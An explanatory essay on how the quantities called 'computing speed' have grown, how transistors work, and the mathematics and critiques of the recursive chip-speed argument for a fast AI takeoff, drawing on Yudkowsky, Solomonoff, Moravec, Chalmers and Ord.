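# Doubling computing speed as an argument for fast AI takeoff, and the physical limits of silicon

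## Moore's law, computing speed and how a transistor works

Computing speed has doubled about every two years for decades. If AI systems take over chip research and run on the chips they improve, each doubling makes the AI systems work faster, so the next doubling should arrive sooner. AI could then go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time.

A fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or a few years. The pace determines how long people would have to notice and correct mistakes.

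The argument relies on a distinction between calendar time, which is ordinary clock time, and subjective time, which is counted in the thinking steps of a mind that may run faster than a human one. An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person gets through ten subjective years in one calendar year, so a two-year project that consisted entirely of thinking would take it about ten weeks. The argument also relies on the assumption that chip progress keeps a steady pace in subjective time, and therefore speeds up in calendar time.

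The argument for a fast takeoff depends heavily on what has been doubling. "Computing speed" can refer to several quantities that grow at very different rates. The best known is the one in Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip, which does not measure speed.

### What Gordon Moore counted

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965. That April, he suggested in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) that by 1975 economics might favour putting as many as 65,000 components on a single chip. He based the forecast on a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Putting more components on a chip spreads the fixed costs, until defects ruin too many chips.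 In 1965 the number that minimised the cost per component was around 50. Doubling it every year for ten years gives about 51,000, which is close to Moore's figure.

Ten years later, Moore's *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) attributed only part of the growth to larger chips and much of the rest to finer patterns. The first integrated circuits of 1961 had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and a 1975 device had lines 5 micrometres wide. Shrinking components by a factor of five in both directions fits 25 times as many into the same area. Moore also lowered his forecast. In the passage that WikiChip reproduces, he thought the pace might slow to roughly one doubling every two years by about 1980. He expected the trend to reach its limits around 1985.

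The two-year version became the standard one. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years with minimal rise in cost. The law is an observation about an industry, but chip makers also used it as a planning target, so it was partly self-fulfilling. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that admirers have called the law "the only stable ruler" for companies to rely on, given that Moore halved the rate after a decade.

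A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(t/2) in t years, or 32 times in ten years, about 1,000 times in twenty and about 33 million times in fifty. Small changes in the doubling time have large effects. Many accounts of Moore's law give a doubling time of 18 months. That figure comes from Moore's colleague David House, who estimated in 1975 that chip *performance* would double that often because transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous. At House's rate, growth over ten years is about 100 times instead of 32.

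### Five quantities called computing speed

Strictly, Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. On AI chips that number is still rising at about the old pace, partly because some chips now combine more than one piece of silicon in a package. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, put 15.3 billion transistors on its P100 in 2016 and 208 billion on its B200 in 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and the number of transistors per piece doubled every 2.9 years.

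Clock speed is how many steps a processor takes per second, in gigahertz (billions per second). It has almost stopped growing, mainly because of heat. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and its fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 in short bursts, a gain of about 2.5 percent a year. Clock speed is the main factor in serial speed, which is how fast a computer finishes a chain of steps when each step needs the result of the one before. Serial speed has grown somewhat more than clock speed, since designers found ways to fit more work into each step, but it too has fallen far behind a two-year doubling. This is a problem for the doubling argument because a thought that builds on the previous one has to wait for it, which makes serial speed the measure closest to how fast a single mind can think.

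Designers have used most of the extra transistors to do many operations at once. Throughput is the number of operations a computer does per second, including simultaneous ones, and for AI the usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, found that throughput per chip grew 36 percent a year across AI hardware, doubling every 2.3 years. That figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number has 16 binary digits.

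Leading chips have sped up faster than the general trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that their speed has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, doubling roughly every 18 months. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same rate for the chips in the largest AI systems between 2019 and 2025. They think these chips improved faster because the largest systems mostly contain the best chips of their day, while the general trend averages in weaker ones.

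Some of this growth came from using fewer bits per number and cannot be repeated. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains of this kind were gone by 2025.

The rapid growth of throughput is popularly known as Huang's law, which holds that the performance of graphics processors more than doubles every two years. It is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who remarked in 2018 that the company's graphics processors, the family from which most AI chips descend, were 25 times as fast as five years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have predicted a factor of ten. (The factor of ten assumes House's 18-month doubling. A two-year doubling gives less than six.) Whether Huang's law is true depends on which chips one counts. Growth of 36 percent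 a year compounds to 1.85 times in two years, just short of doubling, while growth of 60 percent a year compounds to 2.56 times. Huang's law still depends partly on Moore's, because extra transistors supply part of the gain. The rest comes from designs better suited to AI, including the shorter numbers.

Buyers care more about operations per dollar. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what customers spent on them, and found that performance per dollar improved by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 the improvement was only about 6 percent a year, and then it jumped to roughly a doubling per year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters that include one big change of generation are weak evidence of a trend.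 Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 32 percent a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years, which is probably the safer rate to project forward.

The fastest growth by far is in total installed computing power, commonly measured in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip of 2022). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running, and the world's stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs are not statistically significant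 and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

Compounding each rate over ten years shows how far apart these quantities are:

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Doubling time | Factor after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (P100 to B200) | 39% | 2.1 years | 26 |
| Clock speed | 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 |
| Throughput per chip, all AI chips | 36% | 2.3 years | 22 |
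| Throughput per chip, leading chips | 60% | 1.5 years | 110 |
| Operations per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years | 54 |
| Operations per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years | 16 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 150% | 9 months | 9,500 |

A forecast that applies one row's doubling time to another can be wrong by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Better chips and more chips

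The last row grows much faster than the others because it includes growth from buying more chips. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the world in AI computing in 2019 with 27,648 chips. Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. It had about seven times as many chips, so performance per chip must have risen by a similar factor. Pilz and colleagues found the same even split across the leading systems of those years. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so total performance grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

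Better chips account for less of the growth in computing used to train individual AI models. Epoch AI found that the number of chips per training run grew 1.69 times a year, the speed of each chip 1.41 times and the length of the run 1.53 times. Because these factors multiply, their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where faster chips supplied about 27 percent of the growth, more chips 41 percent and longer runs the remaining third. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training computation since 2010 to higher spending.

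World totals fall in between. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Combined with a 49 percent annual improvement in computing power per dollar, that implies new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches the measured growth. The improvement per dollar accounts for about 43 percent of that growth, or about a third if one uses the slower long-run rate of around 30 percent. The split can be more uneven in a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026 while shipping 65 percent more chips, so nearly three quarters of the increase came from shipping more chips.

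Better chips account for between a quarter and a half of the recent growth in AI computing, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. The doubling argument is about better chips, but growth in spending also has a limit. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Ten more years of 70 percent annual growth would multiply that spending by 200, to about twice the world's current output. Electricity may limit growth sooner. Pilz and colleagues calculated that on current trends the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips and 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

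### How a transistor works

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Nearly all modern chips use the field-effect transistor, in which electrons enter at one terminal, the source, and leave at another, the drain. The channel, a short stretch of silicon between the two, does not conduct while the switch is off. The gate, which is the control electrode, sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin layer called the gate insulator.

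In the most common form, a positive voltage on the gate turns the switch on. The voltage creates an electric field that reaches through the insulator and draws electrons into the channel, which begins to conduct. When the voltage is removed, the electrons disperse and the switch turns off. Ideally, no current crosses the insulator. Two such switches in a row pass current only if both are on, which is the logical operation "and". Chips do all their arithmetic with combinations of this kind.

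Shrinking a whole transistor used to make it faster, more energy-efficient and cheaper. Turning a transistor on means filling its gate with electric charge, and a smaller gate needs less. The electrons also have a shorter channel to cross, so the transistor switches faster. Each switch uses less energy because it moves less charge, and because a lower voltage produces the same electric field over a shorter distance. A factory processes a whole disc of silicon at once, so its expenses depend much more on the area of silicon than on the number of transistors, and fitting more transistors into the same area made each one cheaper.

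Suppose engineers cut every length to 0.7 of its former value, including the thickness of the insulator, and cut the voltage by the same proportion. Each transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the chip at nearly the same cost. Each switches about 1.4 times as fast and consumes half the power. The full chip therefore does 2.8 times as much switching per second without giving off more heat. One such step every two years doubles performance about every 16 months, close to House's estimate.

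Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* quotes Moore's 1965 observation that shrinking transistors allows "higher speed for the same power per unit area". Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the rule in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. It requires the insulator to get thinner and the voltage to fall in proportion as the transistor shrinks. By the mid-2000s the insulator was only a few atoms thick and the voltage had almost stopped falling. After that, transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous but hardly got faster.

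## The doubling argument and its arithmetic

In November 1996, members of the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change, were arguing about whether machine intelligence would grow without limit. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied that machines would not need to get smarter, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". He wrote that if computing power doubles every two subjective years for the researchers, it becomes infinite four years after AI researchers match human ones.

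### The four-year series

Yudkowsky made the same argument that year in an essay, *Staring at the Singularity*. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the passage and considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, by which he means infinite change in a finite time. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers' work produces the doublings, so each one takes two years of work as the researchers experience time.
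3. AI systems as able as human researchers take over the work, and they run on the chips they improve. When the chips become twice as fast, so do the researchers.
4. Nothing else holds the researchers back. They never wait for factories, experiments or money, each doubling takes no more work than the last, and physical limits are far away.

Yudkowsky did not state the fourth premise in 1996, but the conclusion needs it.

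At first the AI researchers think at human speed, so their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run twice as fast and get through the next two years of work in one. After that they run four times as fast and need six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total calendar time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4 years.

The sum is finite because each step covers exactly half of the time still left before the four-year mark. After n doublings the elapsed time is 4(1 − 2^−n) years, which gets as close to 4 as one likes without passing it:

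| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Calendar years elapsed | Time left before year 4 | Years needed at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 year | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 months | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 6.5 weeks | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 34 hours | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 2 minutes | 40 |

The first doubling would take two of the four years. After three and a half years, chips would be only eight times as fast as at the start, and nearly all of the speedup would come in the last few weeks.

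The right-hand column also shows the time that the AI researchers would experience. For them, every doubling would take two years, just as it did for human engineers. Similarly, Hutter argues that if the minds and surroundings in a simulated society all sped up together, its inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down.

If each doubling takes half the calendar time of the one before, the total is twice the first doubling time, so a first doubling of 18 months gives three years. The total also stays finite with weaker feedback. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes a fraction f of the calendar time of the one before, the total is 2/(1 − f) years, which is 4 years when f is 0.5 and 20 years when f is 0.9. The total becomes infinite only when f reaches 1, so that doublings stop getting quicker.

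Hanson (1996) objected the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed argument that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. The historical record cannot settle the second point. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so two years of their work has always taken two calendar years, and the data fit doubling in either subjective or calendar time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, acknowledged this and based the choice on prior knowledge about causes, since research produces better chips and the passing of calendar time does not. This is reasonable, but it shows only that work matters, not that nothing else takes time.

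### Letting the speed rise continuously

The series assumes that the researchers keep their old chips until a doubling is complete and then switch to new ones all at once. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky let the speed rise continuously instead. Write t for calendar time, y for the subjective time that the researchers have lived through, and s for the speed of their computers. For human researchers, with units chosen to remove the constants, Moore's law is s = e^t. For researchers who run on the chips, speed depends on subjective time instead, so s = e^y. But s is also the rate at which subjective time passes for them. Hence

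dy/dt = e^y.

To solve this, move everything involving y to one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where the starting conditions fix the constant C. Rearranged, this is

y = −ln(C − t),

where ln is the natural logarithm. As t approaches C, the difference C − t shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and y goes to infinity. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had published the same equation nine years earlier, with "world knowledge" in place of subjective time.

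Calculating a date in years requires the doubling time. If speed doubles every two subjective years, then after y subjective years s = 2^(y/2), which equals e^(ky) with k = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347 per year. Starting from human speed, the speed after t calendar years is s = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/k = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

The answer is less than four years because the researchers now benefit from each improvement as soon as they make it. In the stepwise series, they do all of the first two years' work at human speed. In the continuous version, they start that work at human speed and finish it at twice human speed, so it takes 1.44 calendar years. The time for every later doubling shrinks in the same proportion, and 1.44 + 0.72 + 0.36 + ... comes to 2.9 years. The total falls towards this figure as upgrades become more frequent. It is 4 years with one upgrade per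 doubling, 3.4 with two, and 2.93 with an upgrade after every subjective month.

Yudkowsky's verbal explanation does not quite match his equation. He described doublings that take 18 months, then nine, and so on, which is the stepwise series and adds up to three years. His equation, with an 18-month doubling time, gives about 26 months. This difference matters much less than the doubts about the premises, but it explains why accounts of the same argument give different dates.

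Yudkowsky's method works for any pattern of progress. It takes the curve that relates computing speed to research time and assumes that research time runs at the speed of the computers. If human researchers would have raised speed by a constant amount each year, AI researchers running on the chips they improve would raise it exponentially. When the human curve is already exponential, as in Moore's law, the same feedback makes speed infinite at a definite date. Without the feedback, computers with a two-year doubling time would be only 2.7 times as fast by that date.

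Yudkowsky said this result assumes that the whole economy runs on the chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. It also assumes that robots give the researchers hands and senses that speed up in step with their thinking, and that physical limits have not yet been reached. Finally, it assumes that extra parallel computing power can make a single simulated brain faster, so the end of rising clock speeds does not matter. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to illustrate what strong feedback does to a growth curve.

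Moravec also tried a less extreme version in which humans contribute at a steady rate and computers add to the humans' work in proportion to computing speed: dW/dt = 1 + V, where W is knowledge and V is the computers' contribution relative to the humans'. Speed still becomes infinite, at a date that depends on how much the computers contribute at the start. Suppose human work alone would double computing speed every two years. If computers begin by contributing as much as the humans, speed becomes infinite after exactly two years. If they begin at one percent of the human contribution, it takes about 13 years, and for most of that time the feedback is hard to see. After ten years, speed has risen 46-fold, compared with 32-fold under ordinary Moore's law, and it becomes infinite a little over three years later.

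### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had reached a similar conclusion eleven years before Yudkowsky by another route. Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of how machines can learn from data, asked what would happen once money could buy artificial computer scientists. His model has two changing quantities and two constants:

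- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. It equals 1 at the start.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. It also equals 1 at the start.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price of computing, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.
- A sets how fast a community of size 1 makes computing cheaper.

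The first equation is

dc/dt = Rx.

The community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the existing community. With c fixed at 1, the second equation gives x = e^(At), and x equals 2 after four years if A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

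The two equations combine into one. The second can be written dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first by it gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). So Rx equals R + A(c² − 1)/2, and since Rx is the growth rate of the community,

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The important term is c². A community ten times as large grows about a hundred times as fast, and c becomes infinite at a finite time for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff gave the dates for three levels. Integrating his equation again puts each of them about a tenth of a year earlier, possibly because he used a coarse numerical method:

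| Spending rate R | Years to infinity, as Solomonoff reported | Years to infinity, integrated again | Years until the community is ten times its starting size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

Cutting the spending a hundredfold delays infinity by only 17 years, because falling prices make up for the smaller budget. Spending also has little effect on the final stage of growth. In all three cases the community reaches ten times its starting size a little more than a year before infinity, because by then the c² term dominates and R hardly matters.

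In Yudkowsky's version each researcher becomes faster, whereas in Solomonoff's the same budget buys more researchers each year, all working at the same speed. Yudkowsky's version therefore requires higher serial speed or a way to spread one mind's work over many processors, while Solomonoff's requires only cheaper computing. Clock speeds have almost stopped rising, but computing power per dollar for AI is improving faster than Solomonoff assumed. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and at that rate his middle case reaches infinity after 8 years instead of 11.

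One weakness of Solomonoff's version is its assumption that a community twice as large makes progress twice as fast, since human teams rarely work like that. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that the assumption underestimates machines. He thought multiplying one machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of a single large mind can share everything they know, while human scientists have to communicate through speech. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky held that using more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better designed minds all scale differently. For example, ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

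Later writers have often merged the two versions. Hutter calls Yudkowsky's argument "Solomonoff's law", and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Solomonoff with the series of two years, one year and half a year. But Solomonoff's paper has a four-year doubling time and a growing community. He also remarked that the doubling time would halve once the artificial community equalled the human one, which probably explains the association.

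### Speed and intelligence

Neither version requires any researcher to become more intelligent than a human. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) therefore separates two ideas that people often treat as one. In a speed explosion, faster chips make designers faster, and those designers make still faster chips. In an intelligence explosion, a machine more intelligent than any human is also better at designing machines, so it can build one more intelligent than itself, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good published this second idea in 1965.

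Chalmers considers gains in speed and gains in intelligence logically independent, so either could happen without the other. He stipulates that running the same mind faster does not by itself make it more intelligent. Hutter gives the example of a world consisting entirely of games of noughts and crosses, where a perfect player could get faster forever without playing any better. Conversely, intelligence would rise at a constant hardware speed if chips stopped improving but each generation of AI wrote a better successor to run on them.

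The two explosions can also fail for different reasons. A speed explosion ends when chips stop getting faster. An intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this might fail, a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even compounded forever, these gains would make the machines only 21 percent more intelligent than at the start.

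A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would reinforce each other. Chalmers supposes that every two subjective years the machines design successors that are twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he first saw this combination on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

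The combination is less impressive over a finite number of generations. After ten generations, the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. Chalmers mentions a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Reaching it at 10 percent per generation takes 49 generations, and the machines would then be more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first ones. Nearly all of the gain in intelligence comes from generations that fit into the four years only because the machines are extremely fast. If speed stopped doubling much earlier, intelligence could keep rising, but each further 10 percent would take a fixed amount of calendar time. A fast rise would then need larger gains per generation.

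### Exponential growth and finite-time singularities

Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Its doubling time is constant, so a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite after a thousand years. A finite-time singularity requires doubling times that shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.

If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate dx/dt = x^p, its growth is exponential when p is exactly 1. When p is greater than 1, x reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1), as follows from the solution in Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. This happens at time 1 if p is 2, at time 10 if p is 1.1 and at time 100 if p is 1.01. The singularity comes later as p falls towards 1, but its time remains finite for any p above 1. Yudkowsky's continuous version has an exponent of 2, since speed increases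 at a rate proportional to its square. Solomonoff's version approaches the same form once the community is large.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Moravec's example is dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), for which x = e^(e^t − 1), an exponential inside an exponential. If the factor in brackets is squared, x does reach infinity in finite time, which is a singularity. It would be hard to distinguish these cases using data from a limited period. Ord points out that a growth rate rising from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30 is faster than exponential, but would never lead to a singularity if the pattern continued.

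Ord argues that smooth equations make singularities look easier to reach than they are. AI improves its successors in cycles that each take some time, but a smooth equation in effect allows infinitely many cycles in any period. He treats the cycles as separate steps and proves that a singularity requires the cycle times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. The gains need not grow from cycle to cycle. But if cycles cannot get shorter than some minimum length, only finitely many fit into any period, so no gain per cycle is large enough to produce a singularity.

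Yudkowsky's series satisfies the condition on cycle times. The total time would be finite even without doubling, if the nth generation of machines ran n² times as fast as the first. The cycles would then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation ran only n times as fast, the cycles would take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total would grow without limit. It would reach about ten years after a hundred generations and 29 years after a million.

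A fixed delay also removes the singularity. Suppose each doubling includes three months in which the researchers can only wait, however fast they think. Ten doublings then take six and a half years instead of four, and every later doubling takes just over three months. Speed still rises about 16-fold a year, but this growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model of AI software that improves itself, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its use prevents the singularity.

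Li and colleagues also studied improvements that arrive at random times, at a rate that rises with each one. Randomness does not change whether their model reaches infinity, but it spreads the possible dates over a wide range. Yudkowsky's series gives an exact date because it treats every doubling as regular. If the waits for successive doublings are instead random, with averages of 2, 1, 1/2 years and so on, infinity arrives after four years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. After any number of doublings, the standard deviation is still 58 percent of the expected time remaining.

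### What an infinity in a formula means

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population data. It predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date. Sandberg (2009) notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey of such models, that population growth had already departed from this type of curve in the 1970s. A formula of this kind can therefore fit well for centuries and still fail half a century before the date it gives for infinity.

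Hardly anyone who works on these models believes the predicted infinity would actually occur. Chalmers notes that a finite supply of energy would be enough to rule it out, even without relativity or quantum mechanics. Some economists go further and reject any growth model that produces infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg considers that too strict, because a model can describe growth accurately for a while and then break down when some factor it leaves out becomes important. Ord agrees, and adds that a curve that holds only briefly may still cover a very large range of capability, because so much of the growth happens near the end. On this view, some factor the model leaves out must become important by the date at which it predicts infinity.

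Solomonoff gave the same warning in his 1985 paper. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations as we approach the infinity ...". He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming to sustain progress for "several more orders of magnitude", but admitted that beyond those he had only faith based on past performance.

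Solomonoff nevertheless expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed. In his middle case, with R = 0.1, the community reaches that size about six weeks before the equations reach infinity. By then a dollar has to buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing power as at the start, which takes 13 doublings. He also assumed a thousandfold improvement over the computers of 1985 before the process could begin. For the community to grow a hundredfold, computing therefore has to become almost seven orders of magnitude cheaper than it was when he wrote.

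## Whether faster researchers would mean faster chip progress

The argument for ever-shorter doublings assumes that thinking time sets the pace of chip progress. But chip makers also have to run experiments, process silicon and build factories, and a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would still have to wait for these. Each doubling may also take more research than the last.

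### Using chips and running on them

Engineers have used computers to design new ones for decades, but Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that this feedback is weak. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not learn from how they were built. He took the doubling time to be 18 months and guessed that it might become 19 months with the old machines and 17 with the new ones. He believed that Intel spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories, so a lack of computing power was probably not what held its engineers back.

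Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips. If they received chips from six doublings in the future, they would think 64 times as fast and do 64 years of work in one calendar year. He compared the two cases to buying a single bond, which raises an investor's income once, and reinvesting every payment, which makes the income grow exponentially.

Hanson replied in the comments that a loop in which each factor helps the next does not necessarily produce accelerating growth. He called the model "extremely stark" because it left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. He also could not see how to draw a line between a "tremendous" effect of computers on research and a fractional one in a realistic model with many factors.

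A few weeks earlier, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson had argued that tools sometimes improve one another in a rapid burst, but that such bursts usually run out quickly. His example was Douglas Engelbart's team in California, which built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better tools, and which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart was not running on his own chips, so each improvement sped up the next one only slightly. That is a fair reply about Engelbart,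 but it leaves open how much of chip progress comes from the wider community Hanson described. Another commenter made a similar point about Intel, whose chips also help the people who write its software and build its other equipment. Giving new computers only to Intel's engineers would miss those effects.

The most detailed objection came from a commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering area. Jed thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. The speed of a chip depends on its critical paths, the slowest routes that signals travel between one clock tick and the next. Engineers find these paths by simulating the physics of the chip, and a better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Yudkowsky said he had not known that Intel relied so heavily on such simulations, and asked how much difference computers from ten years in the future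 would make.

Jed estimated that Intel could then go through its design cycles hundreds of times faster. But Jed distinguished chip design from the manufacturing process, the machines and steps that determine how small a chip's transistors can be. Developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not go any faster, so Jed conservatively assumed that better computers would not speed up process development at all. Since the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would mostly gain more designs, and more radical ones, with the same number of transistors. For example, only about a tenth of the devices on a chip of that time changed state at each clock tick, so designers had room to get more work out of the rest.

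This supports the premise for chip design but not for shrinking transistors, which is the part Moore's law describes. Even for design, it is unclear how far a lack of computing power held Intel back. Another commenter pointed out that serial speed had already stopped rising. If Intel's simulations needed serial speed, progress should soon have fallen behind Moore's law, and if they ran well on many processors, Intel could have bought more processors and progressed faster than the law predicted. Parallel software would have had to improve at just the right rate to prevent both outcomes. In the 18 years since, clock speeds have barely risen while the number of transistors per chip has kept growing at close to its old pace, so the serial speed of the engineers' computers was evidently not the main limit.

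### Steps that nobody can think through faster

Yudkowsky's model allows for long periods without progress. He imagined chips stagnating for ten years after 2020 until a hard-won breakthrough. If the breakthrough needs only more thought, researchers running at 1,000 times human speed get through those ten years in less than four days. If they are instead waiting for instruments and physical labor, he said, one should replace the curve for computing speed with a curve for how fast sensors and robots improve. But some of the waiting depends on neither computing speed nor better sensors and robots. Growing a thin film on silicon takes as long as the chemical reactions require, and testing whether a transistor wears out requires time for the wear to occur.

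Suppose that a tenth of each two-year doubling consists of such steps. The researchers then need 1.8 years of thinking per doubling, which shrinks as they speed up, and 0.2 years of waiting, which does not. The first doubling takes two years, the second 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 years, the third 0.65 years and the fourth 0.425 years. After n doublings the total is

0.2n + 3.6(1 − 2^−n) years.

As in the earlier example of a three-month wait, growth ends up exponential and speed never becomes infinite. The doubling time falls towards 0.2 years, or about 2.4 months, which is still very fast, since five doublings a year multiply speed by 32. The outcome depends heavily on the share of each cycle that is fixed:

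| Fixed share of the two-year cycle | Shortest possible doubling time | Years for ten doublings | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no minimum | 4.0 | no limit |
| 1% | about a week | 4.2 | 2^50-fold |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 5.6 | 32-fold |
| 25% | 6 months | 8.0 | 4-fold |
| 50% | 1 year | 12.0 | 2-fold |
| All | 2 years | 20.0 | 1.4-fold |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a job cannot go faster, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. A fixed share of 1 percent hardly delays the first ten doublings, but with a fixed share of one half, that thousandfold gain takes twelve years instead of four.

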